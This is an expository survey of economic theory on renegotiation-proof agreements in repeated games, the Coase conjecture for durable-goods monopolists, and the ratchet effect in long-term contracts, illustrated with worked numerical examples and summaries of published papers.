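In all these theories, an agreement loses its force once the players replace it. DeMarzo, in *Coalitions and Sustainable Social Norms in Repeated Games* (1988), instead supposes that an influential social norm supports the original agreement. As Farrell and Maskin explain, any player can then insist on returning to it at any time. A renegotiation works only if everyone involved gains from it now and at every later point.

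A punishment could start with a damaging fight and then move to terms that favour the victim. Both players might gain overall by skipping the fight and sharing equally. But once the fight would have been over, the victim would do better under the original terms and could demand them. The offender cannot count on the equal shares, so the deal fails and the threat of a fight remains. DeMarzo found that, in a broad class of two-player games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, even when they can renegotiate.

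Asheim uses a similar norm and finds that it can make forgiveness dangerous. Suppose that player 1 has cheated and the norm prescribes a punishment that is bad for both players. Player 2 agrees to go back to cooperation, cheats player 1, and then insists on the norm. Both players have then broken the norm, because neither was carrying out the punishment. Simultaneous departures go unpunished under the norm, so player 2 is not punished for cheating. If this leaves player 1 worse off than the original punishment would have, player 1 does better to accept the punishment than to ask for mercy.

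These results depend on how the norm gets its authority, which the theory takes as given. Two firms that wrote their own agreement last year may see no reason to honour it once they have agreed to abandon it. Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* relies on a less demanding assumption, that people who have cheated find it harder to get others to believe their promises, including offers to cooperate again. This allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach in some games, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes even for very patient players.

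### Proposals that can backfire

Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, describe how the players renegotiate, which none of the theories so far does. They add a stage to each period in which one player, chosen at random, may propose a new plan for the rest of the game, and the other accepts or rejects it. The players always carry out an accepted plan, but what happens after a rejection can depend on who made the proposal.

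Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, illustrate this with two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who are stuck in a relationship worth 0.5 to each. They could cooperate and get 1 each. Other outcomes give one of them 2 and the other nothing. Ann would like to suggest cooperation, but under their norm, if Bob rejects her suggestion, they move to the outcome that gives him 2 and her nothing. Bob would therefore reject it, so Ann keeps quiet. Bob keeps quiet for the same reason. Either could propose abolishing the norm, but the other could reject that proposal too and get 2.

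There is a limit to how bad such a norm can be. Ann can always propose Bob's favourite among the efficient outcomes that she could be made to accept. Bob has no reason to refuse, because no reward for refusing could be better for him. When opportunities to propose are frequent, Ann must therefore get at least about as much as that outcome would give her, and the same holds for Bob with Ann's favourite. In the coworkers' game this limit rules out nothing, because Ann gets nothing at Bob's favourite outcome. In a game of pure coordination, where the same outcome is best for both, only the efficient norm survives. Players whose interests conflict more may therefore be stuck with a more wasteful norm.

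In this model, as under the weak test, renegotiation does not reduce the payoffs patient players can achieve in the prisoner's dilemma. The reason here is that neither player dares to suggest ending a punishment, so even one that hurts both can survive. Bad outcomes can persist for the same reason, so the model gives little reason to expect the players to cooperate.

In later work with Strulovici, summarised in his *Renegotiation in repeated interactions*, Safronov assumes instead that players agree on efficient cooperation whenever they can talk, and that they talk as often as cooperation allows. Punishments are then as short as they can be while still deterring cheating. If a cartel punishes price-cutting with a price war, a shorter war means that each firm needs a larger share of the profit to stay loyal. The war can shrink only until these minimum shares add up to the whole profit. At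 that point, essentially the only possible division gives each firm a share proportional to what it could gain by cheating. A firm may therefore want to lower its costs to make cheating more profitable and so increase its share. In a joint project where cheating means not contributing, a partner may instead prefer to keep its own costs high. The result covers only two players, who must not randomise during punishments.

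### Bargaining power and side payments

Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, also treat negotiation as part of the game, but they restrict what can follow when it fails. At the start of each period, the players can talk and pay each other. If they fail to agree, they fall back on play that may be wasteful, as when workers strike or an employer locks them out. They divide the gains from agreement according to fixed bargaining weights. In a renegotiation-proof equilibrium, by contrast, the players would do the same whether or not they had agreed, so there would be nothing to bargain over.

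*An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) states the restriction as an axiom called no-fault disagreement. After a rejected offer, play must not depend on who made the offer, what it was, or whether anyone made a payment. It can still depend on how the players behaved before the talks. The axiom rules out the norm that traps Ann and Bob, because Bob cannot expect a reward for turning Ann down.

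Bargaining weights then affect how much the players produce as well as how they divide it. In Miller and Watson's example, an agent chooses an effort level e each period. Effort lowers the agent's payoff by e² and raises the principal's by e + e², so their joint payoff rises by e. Suppose both get zero if they do nothing or separate for a period. Payoffs are per-period averages, and w is the agent's bargaining weight.

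Take an agent who has worked hard and has earned the best treatment available. If talks fail, the two produce nothing this period, and the agent has the same claim in the next. By agreeing they gain one period's output, of which the agent gets the share w. Since this is true in every period, the agent can expect at most we on average. An agent who has shirked can expect as little as zero. Effort therefore costs (1 − δ)e² now and brings a later reward worth at most δwe, which means that the agent's effort can be no higher than

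e = δw/(1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with half the bargaining power makes an effort of 4.5, and one with a quarter makes an effort of 2.25. Subgame-perfect equilibrium allows 9. A strong principal cannot credibly promise a large bonus, because the agent knows that the principal will bargain it down later. Greater patience raises effort in every case but does not close the gap. More generally, Miller and Watson find that each game has exactly one total payoff consistent with their axioms, and even very patient players may fall short of the maximum.

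Baliga and Evans reach a much more favourable conclusion about side payments. They find that if players have enough money and patience, any efficient division that gives both more than they could secure alone is strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP), and all SRP payoffs are close to efficient. The theory cannot be used to predict which division the players will choose.

Fines alone are not enough, however. If the players responded to cheating only by fining the offender and otherwise behaved efficiently, the offender could refuse to pay and cheat again. The amounts that each player could get this way add up to more than there is to share, so no division would satisfy both. The punishment must therefore include some waste. To pass the strong test, it must also give the victim so much that no other credible plan would be better for both players. Any single fine is a small part of what a very patient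 victim expects over a lifetime, so a fine large enough to achieve this might be more than anyone could afford. Baliga and Evans's punishments instead combine a fine with a period of play that is unfavourable to the offender. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that a real offender might find such lopsided terms unfair and refuse them, even if refusing left the offender worse off.

In Safronov and Strulovici's model, letting players pay each other can lead to less efficient outcomes. Two players in a pure coordination game will reach the efficient outcome if they can't make payments. If they can, a norm may require anyone who proposes an improvement to pay the person who rejects it, and very inefficient norms can then survive. Baliga and Evans rule this out by assuming that rejecting a proposal has no effect except to leave the existing plan in place. Miller and Watson rule it out with their no-fault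 axiom.

The more realistic assumption probably depends on the relationship. Business partners can usually suggest new terms without giving the other side a claim against them, so the no-fault axiom fits them fairly well. Safronov and Strulovici's examples include failed rebellions and people whose communities treat them as blasphemous or treasonous for wanting to end a harmful tradition. In these cases, a refused proposal clearly changes the players' situation.

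### Agreements among some of the players

With two players, any departure from a plan is either reneging by one or renegotiation by both, but with three, two can agree on a change that the third would refuse. Subgame perfection tests a plan only against departures by a single player, and renegotiation-proofness tests it only against changes that benefit everyone, so neither covers this case. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston pointed out in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (1987) that when players can talk freely, groups may be able to arrange plausible departures of this kind even from agreements that no individual would break. Farrell and Maskin could extend all their results to games with more than two players, but doubted that their definitions would still be the right ones.

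*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) shows how a plan can deter groups as well as individuals. Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Living alone is worth 1 to each of them, and their other payoffs are as follows.

| | With favourite roommate | With other roommate |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bella, 3 | Carol, 2 |
| Bella | Carol, 3 | Ann, 2 |
| Carol | Ann, 3 | Bella, 2 |

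If they chose only once, no pairing would be stable. When Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other. But suppose that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella then gets 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 throughout, so she stays if

3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2,

which holds when δ is at least one half. Carol would be delighted with the whole sequence, but she cannot leave without Bella. Similar threats protect the other two pairings, so the punishment is itself stable.

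The plan works because it punishes one member of the coalition and rewards the other. Ali and Liu find that a coalition can resist punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. Punishments that treat everyone alike tend to fail because they give everyone the same reason to call them off. This counts against using the strongly symmetric agreements of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti where groups can act together.

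The winners in a coalition can use side payments to compensate the member who is due to suffer, but these payments align the members' interests completely only if they are secret. If everyone can see them, the plan's punishments can depend on who paid whom and split the coalition again. In Ali and Liu's model of a labour market, firms and workers can sustain a wide range of wages when past wages are public. When only the employer and employee know a wage, threats about the future have no effect, and the only outcomes left are those that no group could improve on in a single period.

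Large groups also have to decide whose consent is enough to change the plan. Safronov and Strulovici let a fixed number of players approve a proposal for everyone, and do not consider deals among only some of the players. Requiring more votes can allow more norms to survive, including less efficient ones. Under a simple majority rule, no norm survives in some games because some majority always prefers another. Treaties among many countries raise both the question of whose consent is enough and the problem of side deals, which the other members may be unable to stop.

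## Theory of the monopolist who competes with its own future prices

Unlike players in a repeated game, who face the same situation in every round, a seller of durable goods faces a changing market, because each customer who buys leaves and those who remain would pay less. In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) argued that this could destroy a seller's monopoly power. His example was a single owner of all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell only the amount that maximizes profit, but after selling it, the owner can earn a little more by selling further plots at successively lower prices. Buyers who foresee this will wait. If the owner can cut the price quickly, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so the owner has to open at roughly the price that competing sellers would charge. Economists call this claim the Coase conjecture.

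No commitment binds the landowner, and earlier customers have no say in its later prices. Every price cut benefits both the landowner and the people who buy at the new price.

### Why buyers wait

Suppose buyers' values for a good are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the seller posts a price in each of two periods. Everyone has a discount factor of 0.8. A seller with full commitment would charge 0.5 in both periods and sell to half the buyers immediately, for a profit of 0.25 per potential buyer. Without commitment, a seller who had just sold to the top half would want to charge the others 0.25. But nobody who expected that price would pay 0.5. Even a buyer with a value of 1 would gain only 0.5 by buying now, compared with 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 by waiting.

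To find what the seller can actually earn, start from the second period. If everyone with a value above w has bought, the best price for the rest is w/2. A buyer with value w is willing to buy in the first period at price p if

w − p ≥ 0.8(w − w/2),

so the seller can charge at most 0.6w. Its total profit is then 0.6w(1 − w) + 0.8(w²/4), which is highest at w = 0.75. The seller charges 0.45 and then 0.375, and earns 0.225. It loses a tenth of the commitment profit, but the buyers gain more than it loses, since their total surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.1625. In the warehouse, a lock that nobody could open would have helped both firms. Here a binding promise would help the seller at its customers' expense.

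The loss can be much larger when the seller has more chances to cut the price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) solved the same model for up to 200 periods. The table shows how much of the commitment profit the seller keeps.

| Number of periods | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 83% | 62% | 92% |
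| 50 | 83% | 48% | 63% |
| 200 | 83% | 48% | 23% |

The seller's price collapses only if buyers are patient and the seller has many opportunities to cut it. With two periods and a discount factor of 0.99, most buyers wait for the second period, when the seller charges nearly 0.5 because it cannot cut the price again. A fixed closing date therefore gives the seller a form of commitment. With 200 periods and the same discount factor, the seller opens at only 0.115.

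### What the proofs assume

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) analyze the conjecture in depth in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, a report published as a journal article in 1986. In their model, the seller posts a price each period, with no final period, and each remaining buyer accepts it or waits. Their results depend on whether there is a gap between the seller's cost and the lowest value any buyer places on the good.

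In one of their examples, production is free, half the buyers value the good at 3 and half at 1, and the discount factor is one half. The seller charges 2 and then 1. A high-value buyer is just willing to pay 2 now, because this yields a gain of 1, and waiting yields a gain of 2 that is worth only 1 today. The seller then has no reason to charge the remaining buyers anything but 1, and they all buy. Because the gap determines how the market ends, the players can reason backwards from that point. Gul and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional cases, a market with a gap has only one equilibrium path, given a mild technical condition on demand. Prices fall to the lowest value, and everyone buys within a finite number of periods. When price changes are frequent, even the opening price is close to the lowest value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the high-value buyers in the example would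 pay only 1.02.

The seller may still earn a good profit if the lowest value is far above cost. Gul and colleagues thought the case without a gap more relevant, because a monopolist will keep cutting its price until it reaches buyers whose value barely exceeds the cost. Without a gap, however, the market never closes, and even the example with evenly spread values has infinitely many equilibria. They proved Coase's conjecture here only for stationary strategies, in which buyers respond to the current price and ignore the seller's past behavior. For such strategies, the opening price approaches cost as the discount factor approaches 1.

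In the simplest stationary equilibrium of that example, the opening price is √(1 − δ)/(1 + √(1 − δ)), where δ is the discount factor, and the profit is half the opening price. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the seller keeps 36 per cent of the commitment profit if it can change its price once a year, 12 per cent if it can do so monthly, and about 2 per cent if it can do so daily.

### A reputation for high prices

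Without a gap, the conclusion no longer holds if buyers remember past prices. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that as the time between offers shrinks, subgame-perfect equilibria can give the seller any profit between zero and the monopoly profit. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, explain that the threat of the Coasian outcome deters the seller from departing from the expected prices. If the seller does depart from them, buyers start to expect rapid cuts, and its profits collapse.

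Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent a year and the seller in the evenly spread example can change its price every week. If buyers expect rapid cuts from the start, the seller earns only 0.015. If they instead expect the price to open at 0.49 and then fall by a tenth of one per cent a year, it earns almost 0.25. Everyone with a value above about 0.5 buys at once, since the later savings are not worth the wait, and the others buy very gradually. The remaining gradual sales are worth about 0.0047 to the seller, compared with about 0.0038 if it cut the price faster and lost its reputation for cutting slowly. Both amounts shrink in the same proportion as more people buy, so the seller never gains by cutting faster.

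The seller cannot hold the price at 0.5 forever, because after the initial sales it would have no future profit to protect. A gap creates a similar problem, because eventually the seller would rather sell to all the remaining buyers at their lowest value and finish.

The threat would be hard to renegotiate, because the remaining buyers get cheap goods sooner if the seller loses its reputation. The penance in the prisoner's dilemma is similar, because the victim benefits from it. The weakness of the seller's threat is that buyers must expect high prices in the first place, although they would do better if they all expected low ones. Gul and colleagues favour the equilibrium in which the highest price a buyer accepts varies smoothly with the buyer's value. They argue that only equilibria of this kind could ensure that a small change in the market has a small effect on behaviour.

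Sunakawa (2012), in *Sustainable Pricing in a Durable Goods Monopoly*, found that when buyers and sellers are less patient, a reputation lets the seller sustain only prices between the monopoly level and the level that would prevail without it. According to *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, Inderst showed in 2005 that Coase's prediction still holds when buyers suspect that the seller might be too stubborn to cut its price, unless they think this fairly likely.

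Coase's argument also assumes that the seller must deliver at the price it quotes. *Dynamic monopoly with relational incentives* (2010) examines a seller who could take the money and deliver nothing. Buyers might treat any unexpected price cut as a sign of fraud and stop buying, which would remove the temptation to cut. As the seller becomes more patient, the highest profit it can sustain approaches the monopoly profit, so it gains from being unable to guarantee delivery. But the buyers' threat to stop buying is easier to renegotiate than Ausubel and Deneckere's threat, because both the seller and the remaining buyers would rather resume honest trade.

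### Renting, refunds and slow selling

Renting solves the problem because customers come back to the market each period. At a discount factor of 0.8, a good worth v to own forever is worth 0.2v to use for one period. A landlord can charge 0.1 a period, rent to half the customers, and earn 0.05 a period, which is worth 0.25 in total. The landlord has no reason to cut the rent, because a lower rent would attract more tenants but bring in less from the existing ones. A seller with the same customers and no last period would earn a total of only about 0.155 in the simplest equilibrium. Renting keeps this advantage only if the landlord doesn't learn each tenant's value, which is harder to ensure when the same person rents repeatedly. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) notes that such models led some economists to argue that monopolists have a reason to make goods, such as light bulbs, less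 durable than they should be.

A seller can get a similar effect by promising refunds. Butz (1990), in *Durable-Good Monopoly and Best-Price Provisions*, studied guarantees that refund the difference to earlier buyers if the price later falls. Suppose the seller has sold to the top half at 0.5. Cutting the price to 0.25 would bring in 0.0625 from new customers but cost 0.125 in refunds. Because earlier buyers have a claim to the refund, the seller cannot agree a lower price with new customers alone. Certain guarantees earn as much as renting, and Butz finds examples in international commodity agreements and the market for electric turbogenerators. However, Butz acknowledges that these provisions are practical only in special circumstances. For example, the seller could evade a guarantee if earlier buyers could not find out what later ones paid.

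Production costs may also slow the seller down. In *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, Kahn (1986) showed that if producing faster raises the cost of each extra unit, a monopolist without commitment eventually produces the socially optimal amount, but takes longer to do so. Buyers who want the good early then have a reason to pay more, and the seller earns a profit.

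In Kahn's model, that profit vanishes as the extra cost of producing faster falls to zero. McAfee and Wiseman found that the cost of capacity, such as factories or sales staff, protects profit more robustly. Their seller can add capacity at any time but won't pay for more when few customers remain, so buyers can rely on it to keep selling slowly. Even when capacity costs almost nothing and the gap is tiny, the seller earns at least 29.8 per cent of the full monopoly profit.

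With evenly spread values, the share is about 56 per cent. But to earn this much at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the seller would have to spread its sales over more than fifty years. The result shows that Coase's extreme conclusion is fragile, but few firms could plan on a market staying unchanged for that long.

### Leaving no customers behind

The seller is tempted to cut its price only if some customers are still waiting to buy. Board and Pycia (2014) considered buyers who can permanently leave for an alternative, a case Whitmeyer (2026) lists among the exceptions to Coase's conclusion in *More Goods Means More Commitment*. Suppose every buyer could get a benefit of 0.1 elsewhere. The seller would never cut its price so far that the least interested of the remaining buyers got more than 0.1 from buying. These buyers therefore gain nothing by waiting and leave immediately. The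 next least interested are then in the same position and leave too. Everyone either buys or leaves at once, so no customers remain for the seller to offer a lower price.

A seller can also serve everyone by offering different versions of a product. Suppose half of customers value a red phone at 10 and a blue one at 4, and the other half have the opposite tastes. A firm that sells only red phones will be tempted to cut the price to 4 after its first sales. A firm that sells both colours can charge 10 for each and serve everyone. More generally, as Whitmeyer reports, Nava and Schiraldi (2019) found that with frequent price changes and stationary strategies, a seller of several varieties earns the highest profit possible at prices that serve every buyer. Those prices may be well above cost, although the profit can be less than the seller would earn by committing to exclude some buyers.

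### Contracts that are richer than a price

Sellers may be able to offer more elaborate terms than a single price. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) studies a sale over two periods in which the seller can bind itself within a period but not across periods. Earlier research had found posted prices to be optimal, but Doval and Skreta allowed a wider range of contracts and found that rationing may do better. If the seller sometimes turns away a buyer who would have paid, it has less reason to conclude that a remaining buyer has a low value, so it cuts the price less and buyers gain less by waiting.

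However, rationing does not help a seller who can keep making offers indefinitely. Doval and Skreta (2019) proved in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* that such a seller can do no better than post a price each period.

The answer changes again if a contract can carry over from one period to the next. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) study a seller facing a buyer whose value is either high or low. The seller can write a contract covering many periods and, at the start of each period, can keep it or replace it without the buyer's consent. The seller's profit stays above the low value by at least a fixed amount, however patient the two parties are. The contract does not have to be binding if the seller can design it to be one the seller will later prefer to keep.

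Li (2026), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, shows that what a seller earns under limited commitment can depend heavily on the form of each offer. A data broker sells lists of consumers to a producer whose costs the broker does not know. A low-cost producer can profitably serve more consumers, so it will pay more for a longer list. If the broker can offer a menu of lists at different prices, it immediately earns as much as it would with full commitment. The best menu contains something for every type of producer, so no type is left to wait for a better deal.

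If the broker can offer only one list at a time, its worst equilibrium is to sell immediately at the most that the highest-cost producer would pay. If the parties are patient, they can also sustain any profit between that and nearly the full-commitment level. The broker earns the higher profits by making a series of offers aimed at producers with progressively higher costs, and falls back to the worst equilibrium if it departs from the series. This threat is credible because extra names cost the broker nothing and the producer can ignore them. Several lists are therefore equally good for a high-cost producer but differ in their value to a low-cost one, so the broker can vary its later offers without wasting anything. When higher quality is costly to provide, Li finds essentially one equilibrium.

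The range of possible profits may be narrow, though. If consumers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and producers' costs between 0 and 1/3, the broker earns 0.222 in the worst equilibrium and at most 0.231 with full commitment. There is also little evidence on how brokers negotiate. Li cites a survey of more than 210,000 data products, only about 4,200 of which had a published price. This suggests that private bargaining is common, but not that brokers rely on reputations of this kind.

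### Selling many goods at once

Whitmeyer considers a seller with many different goods and one buyer, who values each good at either a low or a high amount. The values are independent, and the seller does not know them. Suppose there are 100 goods, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the buyer. The seller can hardly predict the value of any one good, but the total is very likely to be between 180 and 220. With full commitment, the seller could offer all the goods together for 180 and almost always sell them, capturing most of their value to the buyer.

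A seller without commitment can do something similar if it has enough goods. If it negotiated over each one separately, frequent offers would drive the price towards 1, leaving the buyer with an average gain of nearly 1 per good. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the buyer would pay about 1.01 per good on average to have everything now instead of waiting one more period for those low prices. This amount might vary slightly from good to good, but the differences average out over a large enough collection. The seller can therefore charge a little over 1 per good for the whole collection and be almost certain of a sale, so selling separately at 1 cannot be an equilibrium. Whitmeyer extends this reasoning to every equilibrium in which the seller earns much less than the goods' average value.

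The result depends on how the number of goods, K, compares with the buyer's patience, measured by the discount factor δ. If K(1 − δ) grows without limit, the seller's revenue per good approaches the average value, which is 2 in the example. If 1 − δ instead shrinks faster than a certain exponential function of K, revenue per good falls to the low value of 1. A buyer who values everything highly then loses little by pretending to value everything at 1. The theorem does not cover the range between these two cases.

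The seller may need a very large number of goods to benefit. At a discount factor of 0.99, Whitmeyer's formula guarantees revenue of about 1.47 per good with 10,000 goods. With weekly offers and an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the same guarantee requires more than 100,000 goods. Sellers with fewer goods might do just as well, since the formula gives only a lower limit on revenue. The calculation also assumes that the buyer's values for the goods are independent. If the buyer tended to value all the goods highly or all of them at 1, adding more would tell the seller much less about the total.

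## Theory of long-term contracts and the ratchet effect

A buyer of a durable good leaves the market, but a tenant, subscriber or employee comes back, and by then the other side has learned something about them. Suppose a service costs nothing to provide and is worth 2 per period to 70 per cent of customers and 1 to the rest. The seller cannot tell the two groups apart at first but recognises anyone who returns. With full commitment, the seller would charge 2 in every period and serve only the high-value customers. With no commitment, it sets a new price each period, and customers must consider what their purchases reveal.

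### Customers who hide what they would pay

Suppose the relationship lasts two periods. If only high-value customers buy in the first, the seller knows who they are and charges them 2 in the second, which leaves them nothing. A high-value customer who holds out looks like a low-value one and pays only 1 in the second period. Holding out is therefore worth δ, the discount factor, while buying at a first price of p is worth 2 − p. The customer buys only if

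p ≤ 2 − δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the seller has to charge 1.1 in the first period. It earns 2.3 per potential customer over the two periods, compared with 2.66 under full commitment.

With three periods, high-value customers who reveal themselves give up two periods of low prices, worth 0.9 + 0.81, so the opening price has to fall to 0.29. But low-value customers would also buy at 0.29 and leave when the seller raised the price to 2, so a purchase would reveal nothing about a customer's value. If the relationship never ends, the opening price would have to be 2 − δ/(1 − δ), which is below 1 whenever δ is above one half. Hart and Tirole accordingly found in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* that customers reveal very little in the early stages. When the last period is far away, the seller in this example charges everyone 1 until shortly before the end.

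The ratchet effect occurs when people hold back performance or information because revealing it leads to harsher terms later. The term comes from central planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* describes planners who revise a firm's incentives based on its past performance, so a factory that beats its target can expect a higher one next year.

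In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied relationships such as that between a regulator and a firm. The regulator sees the firm's costs but not its ability or effort. After the first period, the regulator sets new terms, which the firm may refuse. Laffont and Tirole found that no first-period scheme can lead firms of every ability to reveal how able they are.

Suppose one firm is slightly more efficient than another. If both reveal their ability in the first period, the regulator leaves them no extra profit in the second. The better firm could then gain a little by imitating the weaker one in the first period. A bonus could offset that gain, but the weaker firm might match the better firm's costs for one period, collect the bonus and quit. The regulator can prevent both kinds of imitation only by setting the two cost targets far enough apart that the weaker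 firm would find the better one's target too hard to reach. The necessary distance does not shrink as the firms become more alike, because the gain from imitation and the better firm's cost advantage shrink together. When ability varies continuously, the regulator cannot keep all the targets that far apart, so firms of different ability produce at the same cost.

The problem can persist in very long relationships. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, study a firm that can offer a worker only short-term contracts. When both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be highly productive, the firm offers the same contract regardless of the worker's productivity.

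In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) extend Hart and Tirole's model to include naive customers, who buy whenever the price is below their value. Earlier researchers had found that if values can be as low as zero and δ is at least one half, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the service away in every period. That equilibrium disappears when some customers are naive. For relationships that never end, Patel and colleagues found other equilibria in which the seller earns a substantial fraction of its full-commitment revenue, unless δ is close to 1. But with only two periods, naive customers can lower the seller's revenue, because they make a sophisticated customer's refusal a more convincing sign of a low value. The more profitable equilibria can exist even when every customer is sophisticated, so the prediction of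 free service depends partly on which equilibrium people expect.

### What a long-term contract can protect

The seller could instead offer long-term contracts that change only by mutual consent. Suppose it offers unlimited service at 1.1 per period to anyone who signs up now. If δ is 0.9 and the relationship never ends, a payment of 1 per period is worth 10 today. A high-value customer who signs gains 0.9 per period, or 9 in total. Waiting a period and then getting the service for 1 would also gain the customer 0.9 × 10 = 9, so high-value customers are just willing to sign now, while low-value customers wait.

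This contract prevents the seller from raising the price once customers have revealed their valuations. But it cannot prevent the seller from offering a lower price to those who declined, since both sides gain from that. The seller therefore earns what a durable-goods seller without commitment would earn by offering permanent ownership at 11 and then at 10.

| Binding power | Prices per period | Seller's profit per potential customer | Each high-value customer's gain |
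|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Commitment with renegotiation | 1.1, then 1 for those who waited | 10.4 | 9 |
| No commitment, distant last period | 1 until near the end | about 10 | about 10 |

Here, weaker commitment raises the total gain because low-value customers also get the service. Hart and Tirole also find that, without commitment, a seller who recognises returning customers earns more by selling a durable good outright than by renting it, which reverses the advantage of renting over selling.

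### Terms that both sides would rewrite

In a 1989 study of labour contracts, Dewatripont analysed contracts that draw out information by prescribing something inefficient. Once the information is out, both sides want to change the terms. Dewatripont and Maskin illustrate this with a firm that insures itself against hard times. The insurer can see how many people the firm employs but not how profitable it is. To discourage false claims, the contract requires a claimant to spend two periods employing fewer people than would be efficient. This hurts a prosperous firm more than a struggling one, so only struggling firms claim.

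After the first period, however, the insurer knows that any firm with a small workforce is struggling. The job cuts planned for the second period no longer serve a purpose, so both sides gain by cancelling them. But a prosperous firm that expects this has less to lose by making a false claim.

The parties can preserve the second-period job cuts if the insurer remains unsure which firms are struggling. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, and that in the second period another worker would cost 10 and produce 12 in bad times or 18 in good times. Suppose also that some prosperous firms cut jobs in the first period to pass as struggling. The insurer would gain 2 by letting a struggling firm hire one more worker. But this would make the struggling firm's terms more attractive to the prosperous firms passing as struggling, and the insurer would have to pay each of them another 6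 to keep them from choosing those terms. The change is unprofitable if at least a third of prosperous firms are passing as struggling. The parties can therefore keep some of the benefit of the second-period cuts, but only by having some prosperous firms cut useful jobs in the first period.

Other arrangements may cost less. If the firm could not adjust its workforce between the periods, there would be nothing to renegotiate, although such rigidity is expensive when conditions change. The parties might also not install a monitoring system, so that the firm's early decisions reveal nothing. The problem may even disappear if the hidden information changes over time. Battaglini found in *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting* that the best contract under full commitment can then be renegotiation-proof, even when a person's current type predicts the next one well.

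Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that the structure of the credit market can also help lenders commit not to refinance bad projects. Suppose a bad project costs 1 in each of two periods and returns 1.5 at the end. It is not worth starting, but after the first payment it is worth finishing. A lender with enough money will therefore finish it, which attracts entrepreneurs with bad projects. A smaller lender could not afford the second payment, so the entrepreneur would have to turn to somebody who knows less about the project and is less likely to fund it. But entrepreneurs with sound projects that have slow returns also struggle to get credit.

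The insurer can rewrite the contract only once, but inefficient terms are harder to protect when the parties can renegotiate repeatedly. For example, sellers sometimes make the cheap version of a product worse than it needs to be, so that customers who value quality more will pay for the better one. A customer who chooses the cheap version reveals that they value quality less, and both sides would then gain from an upgrade. Maestri (2017), in *Dynamic contracting under adverse selection and renegotiation*, studied such a relationship with no end date and found that as both sides become more patient, the seller loses the ability to profit from these distortions, and they disappear.

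Strulovici (2016), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, reaches a similar result by modelling the negotiations. In each round, one party proposes a menu of contracts, and the other, who has one of two privately known types, chooses from it or keeps the last contract agreed. After each round, the talks break down with a fixed probability, in which case the current contract takes effect. If this probability is 1, the first proposal is final and the proposer has full commitment. As the probability approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches the same outcome, in which each type gets a different, efficient contract. These contracts do not depend on the proposer's initial beliefs about how likely each type is.

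Since the parties reach nearly efficient terms almost at once, they have little left to renegotiate. Strulovici therefore warns against inferring that renegotiation is difficult just because it is rare. The parties may have allowed for it in their first contract.

### Effort that nobody can see

In these models, one party has private information from the start. In models of hidden effort, the parties begin equally informed, and the agent creates private information by choosing how hard to work. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) analyses a principal who can propose new terms after the agent has chosen effort but before the outcome is known.

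Suppose the agent succeeds with a probability of 75 per cent after working hard and 25 per cent otherwise. The principal is risk-neutral, while the agent is risk-averse and has logarithmic utility over pay, so a given percentage change in pay matters equally to the agent at any pay level. Hard work feels as bad as a 36 per cent pay cut, and the agent could earn 320 in an easy job elsewhere. With full commitment, the cheapest contract that induces hard work pays 625 for success and 256 for failure, an average of 532.75.

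An agent who has already worked hard would be equally happy with a guaranteed 500, which would save the principal almost 33. A principal who was sure the agent had worked hard would therefore offer this, and an agent who expected the offer would shirk, so hard work cannot be certain in equilibrium.

The agent must shirk often enough to make the principal hesitate. The contract can offer a choice between a certain 320, meant for an agent who has shirked, and the risky pay of 625 or 256. If the principal later makes the risky option safer, it becomes more attractive to an agent who has shirked, and the principal has to raise the safe option too. Raising it by 1 per cent costs 3.2 if the agent has shirked. It allows the principal to reduce the risk in the other option enough to save about 1.38 if the agent has worked hard. If x is the probability of hard work, the principal leaves the contract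 alone when

1.38x ≤ 3.2(1 − x),

so x can be at most about 0.70. This follows the general formula in the working-paper version by Fudenberg and Tirole (1988). If success is worth 1,000 to the principal and failure 400, the expected profit is about 291. Full commitment would bring 317, and an agent who always shirked would bring 230.

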